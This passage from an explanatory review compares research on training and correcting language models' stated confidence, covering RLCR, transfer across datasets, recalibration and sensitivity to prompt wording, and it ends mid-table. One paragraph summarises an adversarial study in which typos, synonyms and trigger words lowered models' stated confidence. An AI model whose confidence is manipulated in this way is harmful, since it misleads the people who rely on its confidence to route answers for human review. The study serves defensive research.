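The ranking is equally good on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.75. But the correct confidence for "sure" falls from 91% on the easy set to 53% on the hard one, the same as for "unsure" on the easy set. If the model learned from the easy questions to state 91% and 53%, its ECE would be 0 on the easy set and 0.40 on the hard one. To stay calibrated, it would have to detect that the whole subject is harder and lower both numbers.

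### Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets

Damani and colleagues trained models on HotpotQA, then tested them without further training on six other datasets: trivia (TriviaQA), obscure facts (SimpleQA), everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500). The table compares results on HotpotQA with the average over these six.

| Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other six | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other six | Accuracy, other six (%) |
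|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 53.3 |
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 53.9 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 56.2 |

Training on correctness alone made calibration on the other datasets slightly worse than it was before training, while RLCR roughly halved the original calibration error. RLCR's AUROC was almost the same on those datasets as on HotpotQA, but its ECE was seven times as large.

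The results behind these averages differ greatly between datasets. The last column below gives the Brier score a model would get on each dataset if it always stated its average accuracy there as its confidence.

| Test set | Accuracy, RLCR (%) | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | Brier score, RLCR | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
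| GPQA | 41.5 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 86.3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

RLCR's AUROC was above the correctness-only model's 0.50 on all six sets, although the difference on GPQA is within the margin of error. Its ECE was lower than the correctness-only model's on only four. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR's ECE was more than three times as high, because the correctness-only model states 85% to 100% confidence on everything and is right about 91% of the time there. Damani and colleagues call this match between confidence and accuracy spurious, and choosing by ECE alone on CommonsenseQA would favor the wrong model.

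The two worst results for RLCR are errors in opposite directions. The ECE of 0.34 on SimpleQA must come mostly from overconfidence, since only 12% of the answers were right, while the ECE of 0.30 on CommonsenseQA must come mostly from underconfidence, since 91% were right. If nearly all of each error runs in one direction, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of about 15 points when accuracy differed by 79.

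One SimpleQA question is who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The correctness-only model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model wrote that it would need to look the answer up, gave a different wrong name, wrote that this person was not well known in the field, and stated 25% confidence. That is a big improvement, but 25% is still high for a name the model had no evidence for.

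RLCR clearly beat a model that always states its average accuracy on the dataset as its confidence only on TriviaQA. This baseline is demanding, since nobody knows a model's accuracy on a new subject before grading some answers. Still, on the other five datasets, RLCR gained no more from giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones than it lost from being too confident or not confident enough overall.

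Damani and colleagues also checked confidence without using an answer key. They sampled several responses to the same question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. If only one answer can be right, the sum should not exceed 100%. Three different answers at 50% each, for example, can't all be calibrated. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums were close to 100%. On the other subjects, the sums were often higher, though nearer to 100% than the correctness-only model's.

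Part of the difference between datasets may come from how answers were graded. In training, an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. For example, the RLCR model gave the actor Jacques Sernas's nationality as "French" with 40% confidence. The reference was "Lithuanian-born French", so exact matching would mark the answer wrong. For four of the six other datasets, a language model judged the answers and could accept different wordings. A model that has learned how often its answers match exactly will state confidence levels that are too low for a more lenient grader.

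On datasets it wasn't trained on, the RLCR model's average accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the correctness-only model's, and nearly all of the gain came from the two mathematics sets. Correctness-only training on HotpotQA lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 46.8% to 38.6%, while RLCR lowered it only to 45.4%. The experiments don't isolate the reason for this difference.

RLCR also improved calibration in two other models trained on HotpotQA. Average ECE on the other six datasets was 0.20 with RLCR and 0.48 with correctness-only training for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.17 and 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. With RLCR, Qwen3-8B was better calibrated on the new subjects than on HotpotQA, where its ECE was 0.23.

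### Trained on mathematics, tested elsewhere

For the opposite direction, Damani and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on five other datasets. One of these models had a short supervised warm-up before RLCR, which they added because the model's written doubts about its mathematics were generic. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, write analyses of 500 solutions, without confidence numbers, and trained the model to imitate them. Each cell in the table gives the values for correctness-only training, RLCR, and RLCR after the warm-up, in that order.

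| Test set | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.43 / 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.67 / 0.72 |
| GPQA | 0.53 / 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.50 / 0.57 / 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | 0.55 / 0.18 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.61 / 0.65 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.13 / 0.34 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.62 / 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 0.84 / 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.52 / 0.60 |
| Average | 0.49 / 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.52 / 0.60 / 0.66 |

RLCR's calibration was again worst on CommonsenseQA and SimpleQA and again among its best on TriviaQA, even though the training subject was now mathematics. Accuracy on the new questions seems to matter more than their similarity to the training questions. The ranking of right answers above wrong ones by confidence declined more than it had after HotpotQA training. RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects, and with the warm-up it fell from 0.78 to 0.66.

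The warm-up version had the best calibration but the worst accuracy, which averaged 43.8% on the five datasets, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 52.5% for correctness-only training. Damani and colleagues read its responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, as if every question were a mathematics problem. They had first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget what it knew.

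When the prompt also told the model not to answer with arbitrary numbers if a question had nothing to do with mathematics, average accuracy rose to 49.8%. Calibration got slightly worse, with ECE rising from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.62. Some of the warm-up's apparent advantage may therefore have come from the misplaced numbers, because it is easy to assign low confidence to a number given as the answer to a question about a person. With the extra instruction, the AUROC was only 0.02 above plain RLCR's.

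### Is calibration a transferable skill?

Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that their model learned a transferable "meta-skill", independent of factual knowledge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with a reward equal to RLCR's and tested it on SimpleQA, where the model knows very few of the answers. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on how answers are grouped.

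| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 6.2 | 0.821 | 0.561 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after training | 5.8 | 0.459 | 0.704 | 0.341 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.436 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2 | 0.307 | 0.664 | 0.327 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8 | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.178 |

The fall in calibration error is weak evidence that the model learned to tell which of its answers are doubtful. When a model is wrong 94% of the time, lowering every stated confidence reduces the error even if the model can't tell them apart. The figures imply that average confidence was about 88% before training and about 52% after it. A model that stated 52% for every answer would have the same calibration error as the trained model and a better Brier score, about 0.27. Stating 6% every time would give a calibration error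 of almost zero and a Brier score of 0.055.

The match with Gemini 2.5 Pro is also less impressive than it looks, because both models were far too confident. Gemini was right about half the time but almost always stated near-certainty. The trained Qwen model was right about one time in seventeen but stated about 50% confidence on average, so the two models' calibration errors are almost equal in size.

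Wu and colleagues also measured how often each model would answer when right and abstain when wrong if it answered only when its confidence was at least 50%. Training raised this share from 14.2% to 54.0%, but abstaining on every question would have scored about 94%. They acknowledge that judging one's own answers is easiest when accuracy is very low or very high, so they used harder mathematics, with accuracy nearer 50%, for their main comparison.

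The rise in AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 is better evidence. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence number wouldn't change the order of the answers, so the trained model's confidence must contain more information about which answers are right. If the test used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, even 6% accuracy would give about 250 right answers, enough that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

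It is less clear that the confidence reward caused the gain on SimpleQA. Wu and colleagues also trained a model only for correctness, but their SimpleQA results don't include its stated confidence. On BeyondAIME, a set of very hard mathematics problems, correctness-only training raised AUROC from 0.715 to 0.786, so some of the SimpleQA gain could come from reinforcement learning on mathematics in general.

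The mathematics models of Damani and colleagues provide the missing comparison, though with a different base model. On SimpleQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.84 to 0.54 relative to correctness-only training, but AUROC was 0.52 with RLCR and 0.53 without it. The confidence reward lowered the model's stated confidence but did not improve how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. The warm-up version reached an AUROC of 0.60. The two studies differ in the model, the training problems and the prompt, so the reason for their different AUROC results is unknown. If any such training produced a general skill, that skill would have appeared in both studies.

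Wu and colleagues also took confidence from the critic, a second network that predicts the reward during training. On BeyondAIME, it had the lowest calibration error of all the models they tested, 0.061. On SimpleQA, its error was 0.665, much worse than with stated confidence, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was slightly higher at 0.734. They conclude that the critic generalises less well, which is true of the overall level of its confidence but not of how well it ranks answers.

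### Correcting the numbers on one dataset and using them on another

Instead of training the model, a developer can use graded answers to correct the confidence values it produces. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested whether such a correction works on a dataset it wasn't fitted to. They corrected the average token probability of the final answer rather than a stated confidence, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

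Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.4% of GSM8K problems correctly, but 35.0% of those in GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Its average confidence score fell only from about 99% to 97%.

The two corrections compared are isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls, and Platt scaling, which adjusts all the scores with a simple formula. The last three columns give the expected calibration error (ECE) on the dataset used for testing.

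| Model | Fitted on | Tested on | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |

When Ma, Schell and colleagues fitted and tested isotonic regression on the same dataset, the expected calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.08. They describe transfer between datasets as asymmetric, because corrections fitted on the easier dataset helped on the harder one, but the reverse mostly hurt.

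Suppose a model always states 95% confidence, but gets 80% of an easy set right and 40% of a hard set. A correction fitted on the easy set replaces 95% with 80%, which reduces the error on the hard set from 55 points to 40. A correction fitted on the hard set replaces 95% with 40%, which raises the error on the easy set from 15 points to 40. Both corrections leave an error equal to the difference in accuracy between the two sets, and one looks helpful and the other harmful only because the starting errors were different.

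The isotonic results fit this explanation. Llama's accuracy differed by 47 points between the sets, and its ECE after transfer was 0.41 in one direction and 0.36 in the other. Qwen's accuracy differed by 24 points, and its ECEs were 0.26 and 0.30. The correction from GSM8K to GSMHard is therefore no more accurate than the reverse, but there is more overconfidence for it to remove.

Platt scaling on Qwen was an exception, where the correction learned on GSMHard slightly improved calibration on GSM8K. This is probably because the formula keeps probabilities extremely close to 100% fairly high, and Qwen's probabilities were closer to 100% on GSM8K, the easier set.

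Corrections transferred even less predictably between models. Isotonic regression fitted to Qwen's GSM8K scores raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to 0.624, whereas the correction fitted to Qwen's GSMHard scores lowered Llama's ECE on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.095. Qwen's scores averaged more than 99.9%, so a score of 97% is unusually low for Qwen but ordinary for Llama. A correction learned from Qwen therefore probably turns Llama's ordinary scores into very low ones, which would be far too low when Llama is mostly right but about correct when it is mostly wrong.

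### When difficulty isn't the problem

Differences in difficulty don't explain every failure of calibration to transfer. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, limited the differences in accuracy between datasets and still found no reliable transfer between broad subjects.

Kale used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict whether an answer is right from a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). One probe used the hidden state before the model had written its answer. Another used the state after the answer and was more accurate. Kale then trained a second "before" predictor to imitate the "after" probe's outputs, which is the distillation in the title. The aim is to estimate confidence without generating a full answer.

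The experiments covered five open-weight models and nine datasets in three domains: factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. The table gives average ECE after training on 500 examples.

| Training data | Ordinary probe before the answer | Distilled predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.225 | 0.186 |
| Other datasets in the same domain | 0.306 | 0.273 |
| A different domain | 0.601 | 0.561 |

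Within a domain, distillation lowered the error for all five models at this sample size, and factual recall transferred best. Between domains, the distilled predictor beat the ordinary probe at three of the seven sample sizes Kale tried and lost at the other four. More training data didn't steadily reduce the error for either method, and Kale reports this as a negative result.

An ECE around 0.6 is very poor on these datasets. Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set. A predictor that always gave 50% would have an ECE of at most 0.15, lower than any figure in the table. The selection also kept the datasets similar in difficulty, so a change in average accuracy can't explain the failure to transfer between domains. More likely, wrong answers in mathematics go with different hidden-state patterns than wrong answers in factual recall.

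The results don't include AUROC for transfer between domains, so the probes may have kept some ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Kale also trained these probes on a few hundred examples, whereas RLCR changes the whole model over thousands of questions. The results are evidence against the idea that every model contains one general signal of correctness that a simple classifier can learn on any subject, but they don't show that training a model to state its confidence must fail in the same way.

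### What helps calibration carry over?

Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with three alternatives trained on the same HotpotQA questions. The first used a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the correctness-only model's responses were right. The second added a calibration reward after correctness-only training. The third gave half a point for abstaining and didn't train a confidence number.

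| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other six | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward added afterwards | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Reward for abstaining | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

RLCR's advantage in ECE over the first two alternatives is small, but its ranking of answers by confidence carried over to other subjects much better. The difference is clearest after training on mathematics. The classifier then had a higher AUROC than RLCR on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67) but a lower one on the other subjects (0.55 against 0.60). A classifier can do well by learning what wrong mathematics solutions look like, which helps little with trivia.

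Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for RLCR's better transfer. First, the model writes about the uncertainty in its answer before giving a number. Second, its accuracy keeps changing during training, which prevents it from learning fixed confidence values. Third, the same network produces the answer and the confidence, so it can use whatever led to the answer when it produces the confidence.

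They tested only the first of these. When they left out the written analysis at test time, RLCR's average ECE on the other six datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding an analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE from 0.46 to 0.39. Writing out doubts therefore helps on new subjects too, but the reward contributes more, as it did on HotpotQA. The scoring rule seems to matter little, since RLCR with the log score instead of the Brier score also had an ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets.

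Calibration was best on test sets where the model was right about 40% to 60% of the time. Trivia was among the best subjects after training on either HotpotQA or mathematics. Moderate accuracy isn't enough by itself, because the model trained on HotpotQA was right on 45% of MATH-500 and still had an ECE of 0.19. Calibration was worst on very easy and very hard subjects in both experiments. A broader mix of training questions might help, because training on subjects the model mostly gets right and subjects it mostly gets wrong would reward it for telling them apart. Damani and colleagues also expect more varied training data to help, but they didn't test it.

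If a model's confidence still ranks its answers well on a new subject but is too high or too low overall, a small number of graded answers from that subject can fix most of the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, Ma, Schell and colleagues found that 50 graded examples from a dataset were enough to substantially reduce calibration error on it. The harder dataset needed fewer examples than the easier ones. On an easy dataset, most answers in a small random sample are confident and right, so the sample provides little information about how often the model is confidently wrong.

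## Does calibration survive a change in the way confidence is asked for?

Calibration doesn't reliably survive a large change in how the prompt asks for confidence. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained models either to state their confidence in a single answer as a number or to pick which of two questions they were more confident about. Each kind of training improved performance on its own task but did little for the other. Smaller changes, such as a new scale or an extra sentence in the prompt, also shift stated confidence in models without calibration training. Their effect on models trained with a confidence reward is unknown.

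### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

In the first task, the model answers a question and states its confidence between 0 and 1. In the second, it sees two questions, picks the one it is more likely to get right, and then answers both. A model with a single internal estimate of its chances could state that estimate in the first task and compare its estimates for the two questions in the second. Training that improved this estimate should then help with both tasks, while training that only taught the model how to state confidence in the first task's format would not help with the second.

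Steyvers, Belem and Smyth used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses and involves no reward. To make the examples, they had each model answer every question ten times and took the most common answer. They set the target confidence to how often answers with the same level of agreement were right in the dataset, then added random noise of up to five percentage points. Agreement itself overstates accuracy. In their example, 80% agreement might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. For the comparison task, the target was the question whose ten answers agreed more.

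OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B were trained on a mix of MMLU-Pro exam questions, GSM8K arithmetic and TriviaQA. On new questions from these three datasets, training on numerical confidence cut average ECE from 0.59 to 0.06 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.49 to 0.06 for Llama. AUROC rose from about 0.6 to 0.77 in both models. Accuracy barely changed, which is expected when models are trained on their own answers.

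The models were also tested on three new subjects: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical cases (MetaMedQA) and legal reasoning (LegalBench). Each cell below gives the AUROC and then the ECE of the stated confidence.

| Model and test set | Before training | Trained on numbers | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, TruthfulQA | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.13 |
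| GPT-4.1 mini, MetaMedQA | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, LegalBench | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 0.66 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MetaMedQA | 0.54 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.09 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.75 / 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LegalBench | 0.60 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.08 | 0.62 / 0.32 | 0.71 / 0.03 |

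Training on numbers partly carried over to the new subjects. AUROC rose in all six rows, but ECE got worse on TruthfulQA for both models. The models answered about 80% of those questions correctly, so their original habit of stating around 90% happened to be close. The training questions were much harder for them, so they probably learned to state numbers too low for TruthfulQA. RLCR had the same problem on CommonsenseQA.

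Training on a single dataset gave less consistent results. GPT-4.1 mini had an ECE of 0.04 on TriviaQA after training on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 fields. After training on TriviaQA, it had an ECE of 0.38 on GSM8K, and its accuracy there fell from 21% to 6%.

Training on comparisons barely improved the stated confidence numbers. ECE didn't change, which is unsurprising because the training examples contained no numbers and so couldn't have taught the models which ones to write. But AUROC didn't improve either, even though it depends only on the order of the numbers.

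The reverse test gave the same result. The next table shows how often each model picked the question with the more consistent answers, averaged over three datasets. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model and test questions | Before training | Trained on numbers | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, training subjects | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, new subjects | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
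| Llama 3.1 70B, training subjects | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, new subjects | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth base their conclusion mainly on results for new subjects, where both the subject and the task changed. Results for the training subjects, where only the task changed, also show little transfer. In the other direction, comparison training changed the AUROC of the stated numbers on the training subjects from 0.60 to 0.64 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.62 to 0.60 for Llama.

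They take the results as evidence that the models learn rating and comparing as separate routines. That may be right, but the tasks also differ in timing, since a model states its number after writing its answer but picks between two questions before answering either. Kale's probes predicted correctness better after the answer than before it, so a skill that depends on seeing the finished answer might not help much with the comparison task. A model could also have a single internal estimate, with each kind of training connecting it to only one form of output.

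### What training on both tasks changed

Compared with training on numbers alone, training on both tasks raised the average AUROC of the stated numbers on new subjects by 0.03 in both models. It lowered ECE by 0.04 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.03 for Llama. On the comparison task with new subjects, GPT-4.1 mini did better after training on both tasks than after comparison training alone, while Llama did slightly worse.

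These gains are modest and may come partly from a larger number of training examples rather than from the variety of tasks. The models trained on both tasks were also not tested on a third way of asking for confidence, so the experiment shows that one model can learn two formats, but not that learning two prepares it for another.

A separate experiment shows that calibration can get much worse while confidence still ranks answers about as well. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth trained GPT-4.1 mini to state the raw agreement between its ten answers, without converting it to accuracy. AUROC stayed about the same, but ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 with the conversion. The model learned how high its numbers should be from the targets in its examples. If a developer then asks for confidence on a scale that those examples didn't use, the level of the numbers seems most likely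 to go wrong.

Switching from 0.85 to 85% is a much smaller change than switching from rating to comparing, so these results don't show that a change in number format would ruin calibration. They matter more to a developer who has validated a model's confidence ratings and then wants it to choose which of two queries to send to a human, because the validation is weak evidence of how well the model will make that choice.

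### Changing the scale or the key word

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested smaller changes on models without special calibration training. It used seven versions of the confidence request, which changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100%, or 0 to 10), changed the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence"), or replaced the number with phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Stated confidence was less stable across these versions than when only the request for the answer changed, with robustness scores of 0.913 and 0.986 respectively (higher is more stable). Renaming a field from "confidence" to "probability" counts as a change to the confidence request.

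*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared formats that are less alike: a whole number from 0 to 100, five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned 0, so answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above two thirds. The study required a correlation of at least 0.60 between formats to count stated confidence as a stable property, and concluded that it is not one. Some mismatch is unavoidable, though, because a choice between answering and passing has only two values and can't closely match a 0-to-100 scale even if both reflect the same judgment.

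Coarser scales also lose information. In Zhang and colleagues' voting experiment on GPT-4.1 nano, replacing the 0–10 score with three labels ("very confident", "moderately confident" and "uncertain") eliminated more than half of the gain over a plain vote.

Changing the scale can change which answers pass a threshold, even if the model converts its confidence faithfully. Suppose a company accepts answers with at least 85% confidence, then switches to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Answers that used to get 85% must now get 8 or 9. If the new threshold is 9, whether the company accepts them depends on how the model rounds. Models often state multiples of 5, so a large share of answers could fall exactly halfway between two whole numbers on the new scale.

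### Praise, criticism and a toaster

Other parts of the prompt can also change the confidence a model states. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, placing short remarks before the questions. Some remarks criticised the model's earlier answers, some praised them, and some were irrelevant, such as a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The table gives the average stated confidence and the correlation between stated confidence and the probability the model computed internally for its chosen option.

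| Text added to the prompt | Stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with internal probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

The first three kinds of text all raised stated confidence and weakened the correlation, and these changes were statistically significant. It is odd that criticism raised confidence, but the irrelevant remarks did too, so the models may have been reacting to the extra text more than to its meaning. The instruction to match internal probabilities made no significant difference.

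The average score changed by less than half a point out of 10, but when most scores are 8 or 9, a shift that small can move many answers across a threshold. The weaker correlation with internal probabilities is harder to interpret, because those probabilities are an imperfect guide to correctness. The table doesn't show how much worse the scores became at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a developer who adds a friendly preamble to a validated prompt would have to measure that directly.

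Example scores have a stronger effect on the range of numbers. When both solved examples in the prompt carried the same score, the models' own scores bunched together and followed the internal probabilities less closely. A very high example score pushed the models' scores towards 8 to 10. Even a small edit, such as changing an example score from 6 to 5, can remove much of the variation that makes the scores useful if it gives both examples the same score.

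Those changes were accidental, but Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for harmful ones, using typos, synonyms and added trigger words. Their attacks lowered average stated confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers. Most of the defences they tried didn't help or made matters worse. These results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary edit. They matter most when outsiders can write part of the prompt, because an attacker could lower the model's stated confidence in answers it would normally give with high confidence, and so flood a human review queue with them.

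### Why overconfidence can survive a new wording

Although the number is so sensitive to the prompt, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found a reason to doubt that a new wording would cure overconfidence even occasionally. They looked inside two models with 3 billion parameters, which answered a question and then gave a confidence from 0 to 99 in a second step.

They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced its answer in the prompt with the right one, and kept the cases in which this made the model favour low numbers much more than before. Then they traced the difference to attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process it at each position. A small group of these components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the difference. Weakening the effect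 of the top ten reduced ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama 3.2 3B.

They repeated the search on Qwen2.5-3B with three other confidence requests:

| Confidence request | Top-ten components shared with the original | Average fall in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 7.07 |
| How certain the model is | 8 | 10.63 |
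| How sure it is, from 0 to 100 | 7 | 3.75 |
| How likely the answer is to be accurate | 6 | 3.35 |

The overlap is far greater than chance would produce, since the model has about 600 such components. The search method alone doesn't explain it either. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on cases where the right answer had raised confidence, none of the original ten components appeared in the top ten.

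However, these components seem to make the model confident in whatever it has just said, whether or not it is true. Replacing the model's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer lowered its preference for high numbers almost as much as replacing it with the right one, and both replacements led to the same ten components. The wordings therefore share mainly a source of inflated confidence, which is a reason to expect an overconfident model to stay overconfident when the wording changes.

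The effect varied about threefold between wordings, so a fixed correction that suits one could be too strong or too weak for another. Zhao and colleagues used the original wording in their main experiments, including the corrections. The comparison of wordings covers only one small model and one dataset.

### The missing test on reward-trained models

None of these experiments used a model trained with a confidence reward. Ma and colleagues told the model, in both training and test prompts, to give its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1 on a single line after a fixed marker. Their results therefore can't show whether DCPO's calibration would hold if the model were asked for a percentage.

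*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It keeps the training questions the same and varies how the target confidence is written, for instance as decimals in steps of 0.01 or 0.05. But it appears to train a separate model for each format, which tests whether the method works in several formats rather than whether one trained model stays calibrated when the format changes.

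A limited search found no test that changed the scale or wording of the request after reward training, though one may exist. RLCR's calibration mostly held when Damani and colleagues left out the written analysis that comes before the number, but the form of the number stayed the same.

Researchers could easily run the missing test on a finished RLCR or DCPO model, without further training, by asking the same questions and requesting confidence as a percentage, on a scale from 0 to 10, in a renamed field and as a verbal label. A developer can run a similar check before changing a validated prompt by grading a few hundred answers under the old and new versions. If only ECE gets worse, recalibrating the new numbers should fix most of the problem, but if AUROC falls, the old wording is safer.

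## Can the confidence be produced separately from the answer?

Yes, and the surest way to protect accuracy is to leave the answering model unchanged and have a separate program estimate the confidence. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to estimate confidence from a language model's hidden states. On mathematics, the network was slightly better calibrated than RLCR. The language model kept the full accuracy of correctness-only training, while RLCR's accuracy was ten points lower. The method needs access to the hidden states, so it can't be used with a commercial model that returns only text.

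### Asking once the answer is fixed

In the simplest design, the model first answers the question as usual. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and its answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The first prompt doesn't mention confidence, so the request for an estimate can't affect the reasoning.

Producing the confidence separately can prevent a loss of accuracy. Ni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics for correctness only, then tested them on MATH-500 and the AIME and AMC sets. Asking for a confidence number in the same response as the answer lowered average accuracy from 63.8% to 60.2% for the smaller model and from 66.2% to 63.1% for the larger one. About two thirds of the smaller model's loss came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, but the larger model did worse on all five benchmarks. Ma and colleagues had seen a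 similar drop with Qwen3-8B. On five sets of factual questions, the smaller model averaged 31.1% with or without the request.

For the second step, Ni and colleagues used P(True), which involves asking the model whether its answer is correct and reading the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.723 for the confidence stated in the same response as the answer. Its ECE was no better (0.343, compared with 0.339), because its average confidence was 98%. A developer with some graded answers could correct this overconfidence.

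A written number in the second step can be much less useful than the probability of "True". When Damani and colleagues asked a model trained only for correctness to give a number after finishing its answer, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.50, which is chance level. Part of the gap may arise because a model often writes the same number for many answers, while its probability of "True" can still differ slightly between them. But the two experiments also used different models and subjects.

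P(True) requires one more pass over the question and answer and generates almost no text, so it takes less compute than a written analysis. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model write several analyses of the same answer and averaged the resulting confidences. This improved the Brier score only modestly, because the confidence usually changed little from one analysis to the next.

The two-step design also removes the incentive to answer wrongly if the reward for the stated confidence applies only to the second step. The answer is already fixed by then, so the model can raise its expected reward only by stating the answer's chance of being right more accurately. Both steps use the same weights, so training the second can still change later answers by accident.

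### A second model that checks the answer

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a separate classifier, which shares no weights with the answering model. They trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B to estimate the probability that the answer is correct, given the question and the full response. They also trained a linear probe on the answering model's final-layer hidden state. A third method needed no training and averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

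All three methods score the correctness-only model's answers, so they keep its accuracy, which was slightly above RLCR's on HotpotQA. The table shows how well each method estimated confidence on HotpotQA and the six other datasets.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other six | AUROC, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
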